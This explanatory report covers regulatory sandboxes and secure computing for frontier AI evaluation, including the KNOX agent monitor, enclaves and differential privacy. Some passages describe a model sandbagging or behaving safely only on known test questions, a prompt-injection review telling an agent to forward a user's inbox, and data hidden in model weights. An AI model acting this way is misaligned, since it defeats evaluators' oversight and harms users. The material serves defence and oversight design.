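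The regulator can publish a range for the total immediately. If it reports that the total is between 50 and 150, the second developer can conclude only that the largest will spend at most 120, twice the true figure. Readers still learn roughly how big the industry's plans are, which is enough to plan electricity supply. The regulator should set the boundaries of the ranges before it sees the data. Even then, a jump from one range to the next may point to the only company that has just announced a huge data centre.

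When officials warn about a model's capabilities, words are usually more useful than a number. Hospitals need to know which software to update by the summer, not the model's benchmark score. The best wording gives advice without mentioning a developer or its launch date. But outsiders cannot check a warning that comes without evidence, so they have to trust officials, and a false alarm will make the next warning less effective. Officials should keep the evidence and publish as much as they can once the danger has passed.

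### Confidential dialogues in the European Blockchain Sandbox

The European Blockchain Sandbox tried one way of combining private discussion with public lessons. The European Commission funded it to help companies and public bodies that use blockchains, which are shared digital records, discuss legal problems with regulators. It took 20 projects a year and finished in early 2026 after three rounds, according to Leaders League's *Bird & Bird, OXYGY and the European Commission publish final Best Practice* (2026). The Commission's *European Blockchain Sandbox Best practices report* (2024) explains that the sandbox waived no laws, approved no products and did no technical testing.

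The law firm Bird & Bird led the consortium that ran the sandbox, but it had no access to the applications and took no part in choosing among them. Participants exchanged confidential documents on a secure site that blocked downloads. According to the organisers' own assessment in the Commission's report, the site worked well in the first year and had no technical problems. However, blocking downloads cannot stop someone from photographing a screen.

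The second round brought in more than 80 regulators, according to the European Commission's *European Blockchain Sandbox Best practices report 2nd Cohort* (2025). The organisers matched each project with relevant regulators. A project typically had two 90-minute online meetings. For some projects, especially in finance, the regulators also met alone between the two meetings to compare first impressions. The organisers then sent the project team the regulators' questions and initial findings so the team could answer before the final meeting.

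After the dialogues, the lawyers drafted the lessons for publication, and any participant with reservations about a point could keep it out of the report. The published reports cover general questions, such as when data on a blockchain counts as personal data and how to comply with privacy law if it does. Other companies can use this advice without knowing the details of anyone's product.

The veto probably made participants more willing to talk, but it may also have kept the most awkward lessons out of the reports. Readers cannot tell how many points were vetoed. A frontier AI developer should be able to remove details that identify its product or reveal its methods, but not the general lesson. An independent reviewer could settle disputes over the wording.

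A frontier developer could use this format to discuss a legal question, such as how the AI Act applies to an agent that buys things for its users. Its secrets would be more sensitive than those of the blockchain projects, many of which were already close to the market. Three hours of meetings would also be far too short to examine a model's capabilities.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

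A much more sensitive disclosure became public in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when, according to their joint statement of 5 December. The government got private notice of a new capability and time to prepare, which is what horizon scanning is supposed to provide.

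The first public warning came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. In a second statement, the NSA and two other government bodies said that AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The government urged organisations to adopt newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect those standards, so organisations could act on the advice without knowing what the models had found.

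OpenAI and Anthropic also followed the advice, moving their target for finishing upgrades to their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic was much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail. Neither of those affected a system in use, so publication gave attackers little and let other researchers check the work.

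Secrecy caused problems before the official warning. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* reports that rumours had circulated for days that AI companies had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, and that experts criticised Anthropic for adding to the panic by staying silent. Speculation continued after the warning. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that his company had been briefed but could not share all the details, and told people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve systems were at risk. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi replied that the warning was serious but did not justify panic. A short holding statement, prepared when the companies first reported the weaknesses, might have reduced the confusion without helping an attacker.

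Early disclosure can also bring pressure to stop the work. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appeared to be continuing, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A developer that expects such a request may wait longer to report its next finding.

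The NSA protects American government systems but also breaks other countries' codes, so a weakness that a company reports for defence could help the agency attack. The joint statement mentions no limit on how the government may use the findings, and no disclosure to other governments. European hospitals and banks rely on much of the same cryptography. If their governments learned of the problem only from the public warning, they had no extra time to prepare.

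## Setting up a ring-fenced environment for sensitive data

A ring-fenced environment lets people work with sensitive data without taking a copy away, whereas confidentiality rules and use limits apply to people who have already received the data. Developers need this kind of environment when they want to build or test an AI system on records about other people, such as hospital notes or bank transactions, that the holder cannot simply hand over.

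### What Article 59 allows

Article 59 of the EU's AI Act lets developers in a regulatory sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. Data protection law normally limits, for example, the use of notes a hospital wrote to treat patients in developing a commercial product. The developer must meet all ten conditions in the current text (*Article 59*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website).

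| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| (a) Purpose | The system must protect a substantial public interest in health or public safety, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services |
| (b) Necessity | The developer must need the data to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data must not be good enough |
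| (c) Monitoring | The developer must be able to spot high risks to the people in the data, reduce them promptly and stop the work if necessary |
| (d) Isolation | The data must stay in a separate, isolated and protected environment under the developer's control, open only to authorised people |
| (e) Sharing | The developer may share the original data only as data protection law allows, and may not share personal data created in the sandbox outside it |
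| (f) No effect on individuals | The work must not lead to decisions about the people in the data or affect their data protection rights |
| (g) Protection and deletion | The developer must secure the data, and delete it when participation ends or the retention period runs out |
| (h) Logs | The developer must keep logs of the processing while it takes part, unless another law sets a different period |
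| (i) Documentation | The developer must keep a full account of how and why it trained, tested and validated the system, with the test results |
| (j) Publication | The authority's website must carry a short summary of the project, without sensitive operational details from police, border, immigration or asylum work |

Condition (b) rules out much of what a frontier developer might want to do. The Act's high-risk category includes tools that decide which emergency patients to treat first. The developer of such a tool must use representative data and reach adequate accuracy, so it could argue that it needs real hospital notes. The developer of a general assistant outside the high-risk category has no such requirement, even if the notes would greatly improve its product.

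The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Until then, a developer would also have to argue that it needs the data to comply with rules that do not yet bind it. That argument seems reasonable, since sandboxes exist to prepare products for the market, but the developer should get the authority's agreement in writing.

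The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, pointed out another limit in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (March 2026). Article 59 covers only public-interest systems, so every other system in a sandbox still needs a legal basis under ordinary data protection law. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this in the new sandbox rules, but the final recitals, in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), do not. The requirement applies anyway, and a company that mistakes admission to a sandbox for permission to use personal data could break the law while under official supervision.

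The EDPS also wanted each sandbox plan to list the categories of personal data involved and the safeguards for the people concerned. A specific list would help both developers and patients, because if the plan mentions only "health data", nobody can tell later whether it covered psychiatric notes.

People whose data is used keep their other legal rights, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 140*, so a patient could still ask what happened to her medical notes. France, Norway and Denmark also have data protection sandboxes, which offer guidance but no exemptions because EU data protection law does not allow any.

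CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which draws on a Brussels workshop and written contributions, warns that authorities should not let Article 59 become a loophole. It recommends that they record why a developer needed personal data, which alternatives it tried and why they failed. Workshop participants noted that synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, had sometimes proved insufficient in experiments. A developer may therefore have a good case for using real records, but it should have to show that synthetic data failed. The contributors also discussed a company that enters a sandbox with a system trained on unlawfully collected data. Taking part would not make that data lawful, which matters to frontier developers who have gathered text from across the web.

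A separate rule on bias may be more useful to them. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to all AI systems and models, but only where strictly necessary, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). A developer could use the rule to check whether a general-purpose model gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups, but not to improve the model's medical ability.

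### The "five safes" of health research

The trusted research environments used in health research offer a model for the isolated workspace that Article 59 requires. Scotland has a network of them for health records, according to *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)*.

Staff usually organise their decisions around the "five safes": safe projects (whether the purpose is appropriate), people (whether the users are trustworthy), data (how much it reveals), settings (whether the workspace prevents misuse) and outputs (whether the results are harmless enough to release). They judge the five together. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) explains that an organisation with limited resources can concentrate on some of them and still keep the overall risk under control. For example, a statistics office might let a few trusted researchers see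 very detailed records under close supervision, but give the public only broad totals.

In health research, the data holder or an independent body normally runs the workspace, but condition (d) of Article 59 puts it under the developer's control. The company that wants the data would then also write the access list, keep the logs and carry out the deletion, and the hospital would have to rely on that company's account of all three. The developer could instead hire an independent operator whose staff hold the only administrator accounts and follow the developer's instructions within the limits of the sandbox plan. This should satisfy the article and let the hospital ask someone other than the developer how its data is being handled.

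### From approval to deletion

Suppose a frontier developer and a hospital want to adapt a model for emergency triage. A committee first checks that the project serves patients and needs the patient notes, then approves named individuals rather than the whole company. Some environments also make users take a course on how results can reveal personal information. An engineer who moves to another project should lose access the same day.

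The hospital then prepares the data, replacing names with codes and storing the key to those codes outside the workspace. Codes work well for tables but less well for doctors' notes, which may mention a patient's unusual job or a daughter's name, so the hospital should load only the notes the triage task needs. It also has to control what the developer brings in, because someone with an electoral roll could match ages and postcodes to identify patients. The operator of a secure environment typically blocks users from importing outside data without permission, according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026).

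The workspace needs isolated machines, no inbound internet connection and controls on installing software, as *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends for hazardous biological data. This would inconvenience AI engineers, many of whom now write code with an AI agent that runs on an outside company's servers. A request to that agent could send a patient's note to those servers. The operator would have to install an agent that runs entirely inside the workspace, or the engineers would have to work without one.

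The operator logs who opened which data, what code they ran and what they asked to take out. Someone has to check these logs during the work, because otherwise they will help only after a leak. Condition (h) requires the developer to keep the logs only while it takes part in the sandbox, but the exit report may come two months later. By then, the evidence the authority needs to check how the developer used the data might already be gone. The sandbox plan should require the developer to keep logs that contain no personal data until the authority has finished its report.

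Before any result leaves, a staff member checks it. A table showing that the tool was wrong about 8% of patients would pass. A row for patients over 95 with a rare disease might describe only one person, so the checker would merge it with another row or refuse to release it.

Deleting the data involves more than removing the original files, because copies can survive in backups, temporary folders and the saved inputs of the model under test. The operator should list these places before the work begins and give the hospital written confirmation when it has cleared them.

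### Ring-fenced environments in use

SafeInsights, an American hub for education research, avoids much of this work by keeping researchers away from the data. They develop their analysis code on synthetic examples, then send it to a learning platform that holds students' records. The platform reviews the code, runs it in its own secure environment and checks the aggregate results before returning them, according to *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026). A frontier developer could test a finished model this way, but it could hardly investigate a strange failure without seeing the record that caused it.

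Singapore's privacy-technology sandbox tests ways for organisations to combine data they cannot show each other. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (Brannvall, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) lists four published studies. One, with Mastercard, examined how banks could share intelligence on financial crime across borders using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. In another, a pharmaceutical company used protected hardware to stop the environment's host from reading partners' data while software removed the identities. The other two covered pandemic data and measuring the effect of online advertisements. All four concern fairly narrow calculations, so they are better evidence for sharing data between companies than for training large models.

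Sweden's data protection authority has used its sandbox to settle legal questions before companies handle real data at scale. In its first pilot, in 2022, two healthcare providers wanted to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They planned to use federated learning, in which each provider trains a model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. The authority identified the legal issues, advised the providers over several months and published its conclusions. Brannvall and colleagues propose a follow-up on when combined results count as anonymous, a question that also affects frontier developers.

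The UK's Financial Conduct Authority took an easier approach with its Supercharged Sandbox, which it launched in 2025 with the chip maker Nvidia. Firms get computing power and test AI ideas mainly on synthetic or anonymised data. Using such data avoids many of the legal problems, but a fraud detector that works on synthetic payments may miss types of fraud that the data's designers didn't anticipate.

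### Lessons from a shared sandbox in Finland

Most of these schemes provide little detail on how to build the workspace. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that several companies and universities could share. The team interviewed senior technical staff at three Finnish companies and built a system with a separate area for each organisation, approval steps and a record of important actions. New users could be approved automatically for low-risk roles, but a person had to approve them for sensitive ones.

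The team tested the barriers by trying to reach another organisation's resources and to use services without permission, and the system refused these requests. The main lesson is that access checks belong in the part of the software that every request passes through, because programmers who add a check to each feature separately will eventually forget one. The team also found that when companies judged whether the sandbox was ready, they cared more about records of approvals and actions than about advanced AI features.

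The development and live versions recorded actions differently, so the team had to reconcile them. An operator who tested only the development version could discover during an investigation that the live logs lacked necessary details. The simple database also had problems when several people wrote to it at once.

The prototype is far from safe for hospital records. It only simulated allocating computing power, so it shows that the approval steps work but not that anyone could enforce them on real machines. It also sends some requests to outside AI companies, including OpenAI, and anonymising them first is optional. The only test file supplied with the anonymisation software was a placeholder that tested nothing. Waseem and colleagues state that their system is not a regulatory sandbox.

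### What a model can carry out in its weights

A trained model is the hardest output to check before it leaves the environment. A reviewer can read a table of results, but a model's individual weights have no readable meaning, and together they can store parts of the training data. A model trained on several copies of an unusual note may repeat it when a user types the opening words. Even a model that never repeats a note may be vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If all the records came from an HIV clinic, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

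Models can leak data accidentally or through deliberate misuse, as *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* explains. Accidental leaks can happen when developers train too long on too few records. A malicious user can also hide data in the weights, because changing only the last binary digit of each weight would barely affect how the model behaves. In a model with a billion weights, those digits could hold a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is enough for 125,000 patient records of one kilobyte each. Someone who checked the model by trying it out would notice nothing unusual.

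Lawyers may then treat the model itself as personal data. In an Article 59 sandbox, condition (e) bars the developer from sharing personal data created there and condition (g) requires its deletion, so a developer could complete a successful test and then have to destroy the model. The EU's new health data law creates a similar problem outside sandboxes, because it lets researchers download only anonymised data from secure environments.

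Many environments have not been ready to make this judgement. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* reports that researchers interviewed staff at twenty of them and found no guidelines, mature procedures or tools for assessing trained models. *GRAIMatter* (Jefferson, Cole and colleagues, 2022) set out to fill this gap with recommendations for British environments. Software can now run some known attacks on a model automatically, and *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) cites a call to automate more checks so that skilled staff can concentrate on the riskiest outputs. But there is no agreed level of acceptable risk, so two environments could get the same test result for the same model and make opposite decisions.

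One way to check whether a model has memorised sensitive data is to plant invented records, such as a fictional patient's phone number, in the training data. If the finished model can complete the invented number, it has probably memorised real records too. If it can't, that is weaker evidence that the real records are safe, because an attacker may later find a better way of extracting data.

The safest choice is to keep the model inside the ring-fenced environment. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* recommends barring developers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous material. Approved users could still send the model questions, with checks on the answers. The hospital in the triage example could run the finished tool in its own protected system, but the developer could not sell that version elsewhere, and outside researchers would struggle to reproduce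 the results.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits by design how much a result can depend on any one person. The developer adds carefully measured random noise during the calculation or the training. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. For any possible outcome:

chance with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance without it

The same limit applies with the two chances swapped, and *e* is about 2.72. At ε = 1, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.72. If a model trained without a patient's record had a 10% chance of producing a certain sentence, training with the record would put that chance between about 3.7% and 27.2%. An attacker who is initially 50% sure that the patient was in the data could become at most 73% sure. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee alone provides very little protection,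 although known attacks may still fail. Methods for training models usually also allow a tiny probability, called delta, that the limit does not hold.

The parameter ε means little unless the developer states what it protects. If it covers one note and a patient has 20 notes, the factor for that patient can grow from *e* to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. Privacy loss also adds up when the data is used repeatedly, so ten separate results at ε = 1 can together reveal as much as one result at ε = 10. A sandbox plan should therefore set a total ε for the whole project, defined per patient.

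A count loses more accuracy when it covers fewer people. A statistician can publish a count at ε = 1 by adding noise that typically shifts the result by one or two. This hardly affects a count of 10,000 patients, but it makes a count of three almost useless. At ε = 0.1, the noise is ten times as large.

Splitting the data between hospitals reduces accuracy, because each hospital has to add noise to protect its own figure. If 25 hospitals each publish a count with enough noise for ε = 1, the total has five times as much noise as a single combined count would. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, avoids this by revealing only the total, so each hospital can add just a share of the noise needed for a single count. Brannvall and colleagues tested this combination of secure aggregation and added noise on four public datasets and found that it significantly improved the balance between privacy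 and accuracy.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more in training a model than in counting, because the noise affects thousands of small adjustments. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues at Google trained a model to read handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 98% without differential privacy, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. Reading digits is an easy task, and accuracy can fall further on harder ones. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch at ε = 2. It performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee applied to each passage of 1,024 word fragments, so a person whose details appeared in many passages had weaker protection.

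### Which frontier work fits

Evaluation is the use best suited to a ring-fenced environment. The developer brings in a finished model, runs it on the hospital's notes and takes out a few scores, which staff can check in minutes. To learn why the model failed on particular patients, the developer's engineers can read those patients' notes inside the environment and leave with a general description, such as "misreads abbreviations for drug doses". A supervising authority could watch the same test and learn before release how well the model handles real cases. The developer also has to trust the environment's operator with its model, which may need separate protection such as a trusted execution environment.

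Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised data, is practical because it needs relatively little computing power, but the adapted weights could still reveal sensitive data. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a billion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations for each weight and fragment. A cluster of 64 advanced chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could finish in under seven hours. The developer can either leave the adapted model inside for the hospital to use, or train it with differential privacy, which reduces its accuracy somewhat, and apply to take it out.

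Research environments generally lack the computing power to train a frontier model from scratch. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 of the same chips about eight years, and few research environments have close to that many. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* acknowledges that existing examples of trusted research environments do not include large-scale AI training. The EU's AI Factories, which offer supercomputers to AI developers, could provide more computing power, and the final sandbox rules encourage authorities to work with them. But according to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, the regulation that defines these factories does not mention personal data or secure environments, so a developer cannot assume that an AI Factory is safe for hospital records.

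Most of the data for such a training run is also public text or code that doesn't need a sealed workspace, and the developer would want to take the finished model out. It makes more sense to train the general model outside and bring it inside for the last stage, which uses the sensitive data. But a developer could reasonably train a smaller specialised model from scratch inside if the training data were only medical scans and the model stayed with the hospitals that supplied them.

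## Testing a model without handing over its weights

A regulator that tests a finished model on held-out questions has to protect both the model and the questions. The developer will not release its weights, and the evaluator, which may be the regulator or an expert body working for it, will not reveal the questions. Running the test in a ring-fenced environment still requires trusting the operator, who could copy the model or read the questions.

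Evaluators have good reason to keep their test questions secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined, and another that found leaks raise scores more in larger models. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building oversight into AI chips, a developer that knew the questions could also train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

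### What each side has to trust

The simplest method is to test the model through an online interface. The evaluator sends questions to the developer's servers and gets answers back, so the weights stay with the developer. But the developer can read all the questions, and if it promises to delete them, the evaluator can't check that it has. The evaluator also can't tell whether the answers came from the model the developer plans to release or from a safer one.

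Visiting the developer's premises makes such a swap harder, because the evaluator can watch staff load the model. A visit does little to protect the test questions, which still have to enter the developer's computers. The visitors may also see code or unreleased results unrelated to the test. Taking away a copy of the weights would solve the evaluator's problem, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights in readable form so that it could keep a test secret.

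A neutral host can hold the weights and the questions for both sides. They then have to trust the host's staff and its security.

A trusted execution environment replaces most of the trust in the host with trust in a chip. Cryptographic computation would remove the need to trust the chip. With homomorphic encryption, the developer could run its model on encrypted questions, and only the evaluator could read the answers, but this is far too slow for a large model. A developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show which model produced an answer without revealing the weights. This would stop the developer from swapping models, but not from reading the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that such proofs are also orders of magnitude slower.

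| Method | What the developer must trust | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Online interface | Very little, since the evaluator sees only answers | The developer, not to keep the questions or swap the model |
| Visit to the developer | The visitors, not to pass on what they see | The developer, not to keep the questions |
| Neutral host | The host, with its weights | The host, with its questions |
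| Trusted execution environment | The chip maker, the software and anyone who can physically reach the machine | The same |
| Cryptographic computation | The mathematics and the software | The same |

An online interface is good enough for questions the evaluator can easily replace. A sealed test is worth the trouble when the questions come from classified intelligence or took virologists months to write.

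### How a trusted execution environment works

Engineers designed these environments, which they usually call enclaves, for customers who do not trust the company that rents them a computer. That company could read the customer's data, or run a different program and return false results. In a model test, the developer and the evaluator also use the enclave to protect themselves from each other. The process described by Trask and colleagues works roughly like this:

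1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The machine's owner can copy the memory but cannot read the copy.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash, a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the software would produce a completely different hash.
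4. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. This step is called remote attestation. The report also includes a new public key for the enclave and a random number that the person asking has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
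7. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed people and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

A matching hash proves only that the enclave has loaded particular software. Somebody still has to read that software and make sure it does not copy the questions to the developer. Ideally, the source code is public, and anyone can rebuild the software from it and get the same hash. Intel and AMD do not publish the code for the deepest layers of their chips, so both sides have to trust that code without inspecting it.

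A developer may also want to hide the code that runs its model, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring code. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive lines. A program would then confirm that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The developer also needs a cap on the total size of the results, because an evaluator's program could hide pieces of the weights in them. Ten thousand answers of one kilobyte each come to 10 megabytes, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes. The cap would therefore prevent anyone from stealing the whole model this way.

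Enclaves used to be impractical for large models because they ran only on ordinary processors. When Schnabl and colleagues tested a small open model in 2025, generating 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in an enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version answered 51% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full version, so an evaluator would have been testing a slightly weaker model than the one on sale.

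Newer graphics chips also have enclaves. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the overhead is under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. Companies already use the technology commercially. For example, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes which software versions Microsoft has approved.

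Attestation can also show whether a developer has replaced the model since the test. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. If the developer later runs its product in an enclave too, users can check that their answers come from the tested model. However, even a minute of further training changes the hash, and the new hash doesn't show whether the change matters. The sandbox plan would still have to list the changes that require a new test.

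### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works against the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. The attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. The attacker can then extract the keys that sign attestation reports from these recordings, and can use them to undermine Nvidia's enclaves as well, according to SecurityWeek. Someone with those keys could make an unprotected machine look like a sealed one.

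*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that the TEE.fail attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, but requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. The company that owns the data centre already has both. TEE.fail therefore shows that a cloud provider may be able to break an enclave alone, which weakens the usual argument that it would have to conspire with the chip maker.

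The location of the machine therefore matters even when the test uses cryptography. If the developer owns the data centre, the evaluator is again relying partly on the developer's honesty. The most sensitive tests would be better run on a machine owned by a third company, in a locked room that both sides have inspected.

### KNOX, a sandbox design based on the AI Act

Attestation shows which software an enclave loaded, but not what an AI agent then did. An agent might read web pages, open files and send emails, and a regulator would want a reliable record of these actions. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes a way to produce one. Its requirements come from the EU's AI Act: the system should check the agent against the rules, hide the model weights from regulators, produce evidence that nobody can secretly alter, and handle several agents and tasks at once. The paper calls KNOX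 the first regulatory sandbox, but KNOX has no supervising authority or agreed legal terms, so it is better described as a tool that a regulatory sandbox could use.

#### The policy manifest and the monitor

KNOX splits the work between two models. The first, the planner, reads the user's request and lists the tools the agent should use, in order. KNOX adds to this list the applicable laws, the operations each tool may perform on the computer, and stopping conditions such as a time limit. The result is the policy manifest for that request. The second model, the executor, then carries out the plan.

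Suppose a user asks for a summary of a product's reviews by email. The manifest allows one call to fetch the reviews and one to send the email. A malicious review might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. The executor may try to follow the instruction, but the planner never sees the review, so the instruction cannot change the manifest.

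A monitor inside the enclave checks every action before it happens and blocks a tool call unless the tool, its inputs and its place in the sequence exactly match the manifest. It also enforces the stop conditions. Because a tool could do something forbidden while running, KNOX adds filters in the operating system that block any file access or network connection the manifest does not allow.

The legal check needs more judgement. American health privacy law may permit a hospital's scheduling agent to send lab results to an insurer to arrange payment, but sending the same results to a marketing company may be illegal. KNOX breaks each disclosure down into sender, recipient, patient, type of information and purpose, and uses a language model to assess whether the law allows it.

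#### A record that several regulators can check

KNOX records every action, including the blocked ones, and links the entries in a chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ seqᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

Here H is a hash function, mᵢ is the hash of entry *i*'s contents, seqᵢ is the entry's position in the record, and ‖ joins items together. Each link cᵢ is also computed from the previous link, cᵢ₋₁, so deleting the third of ten entries changes the third link and every link after it.

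A forger could invent a complete record and calculate a consistent chain for it. To prevent this, the chip protects the whole record with a single signature over the final link and another hash, which covers how the record branches when several agents work in parallel.

A regulator can recalculate the chain on its own computer and compare the result with the signed value. It can also confirm that the hash of the weights matches the model the developer named, and that every permitted tool call was in the manifest. It does not have to trust the developer or any other regulator. If Spain's authority supervised a test, Germany's could verify the record without repeating the test, which would make it easier for member states to recognise each other's sandboxes.

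But recalculating the hashes requires the contents of the entries. The entries contain no weights, but they list the agent's actions and may include a patient's details or a company's plans, so each authority that verifies a record could also leak it. Most authorities would probably need only the exit report and the name of an authority that has checked the record.

#### How well the checks worked

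Duddu and colleagues built 400 test cases, ten for each of 40 toolkits such as Gmail, Slack and a command terminal. They ran KNOX on an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's enclave technology, and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. They used three open-weight models in turn as the executor. For the legal check, they prepared 75 lawful and 75 unlawful disclosures under EU data protection law and American health privacy law, and counted only cases in which the agent sent the data.

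| Check | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 100% | 100% |
| Operations on the computer | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Legal check, with Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Legal check, with Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Legal check, with Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The perfect scores mainly show that the software works as designed, since comparing two hashes requires no judgement. The operating system filters were necessary because the monitor alone stopped only 74% of forbidden operations in a separate set of 100 cases.

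The legal check is much less reliable. With Gemma as the executor, nearly one unlawful disclosure in five got through. The test cases were also easier than many real ones, because each lawful disclosure differed from its unlawful counterpart only in whether the recipient was permitted and the person had consented.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow deployment only if the share of blocked actions stays below a threshold. False alarms would distort that share. If an agent made 1,000 disclosures and 10 of them were unlawful, then at the rates measured with Ministral, the monitor would block all 10, along with 99 of the 990 lawful ones. Only about one block in eleven would involve a real violation. A lawyer should review a sample of both blocked and permitted disclosures before the regulator draws any conclusion from the share blocked.

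Signing and running the checks take too little time to be an obstacle. Signing takes about four thousandths of a second, and all four checks together added at most 0.42% to the running time. The highest figure for any single check was 0.7%. These percentages exclude the overhead of using an enclave.

#### What the experiment left out

The experiment used models that anyone can download, so KNOX had no secret weights to protect. The tools were simulated and returned placeholder replies. Duddu and colleagues excluded physical attacks such as TEE.fail and accept that both sides must trust the chip maker. They also note that the signed report does not directly prove that the operating system filters were on, a gap they plan to close.

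They also assume an honest planner. That is reasonable for a public model from a trusted source, but in a real sandbox the supervised developer might supply the planner. A planner that wrote overly permissive manifests would then pass every check. The authority could avoid this by choosing the planner itself.

KNOX suits narrow products with predictable steps, such as a hospital scheduling agent. Frontier agents are useful largely because they change their plans when something unexpected happens, and KNOX would block each change. It also doesn't measure an agent's capabilities, only whether the agent followed the rules. A horizon scanner might still learn something from the blocked entries, which show what the agent tried to do.

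### Pilots with real developers

The first practical trial of these graphics-chip enclaves between two organisations took place in 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working on data without sharing it, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Instead of real secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset.

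In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the process of testing GPT-2 took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. Reaching agreement would presumably take much longer with real secrets and company lawyers involved. The evaluator could also see the model's full design, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would not be for an unreleased model.

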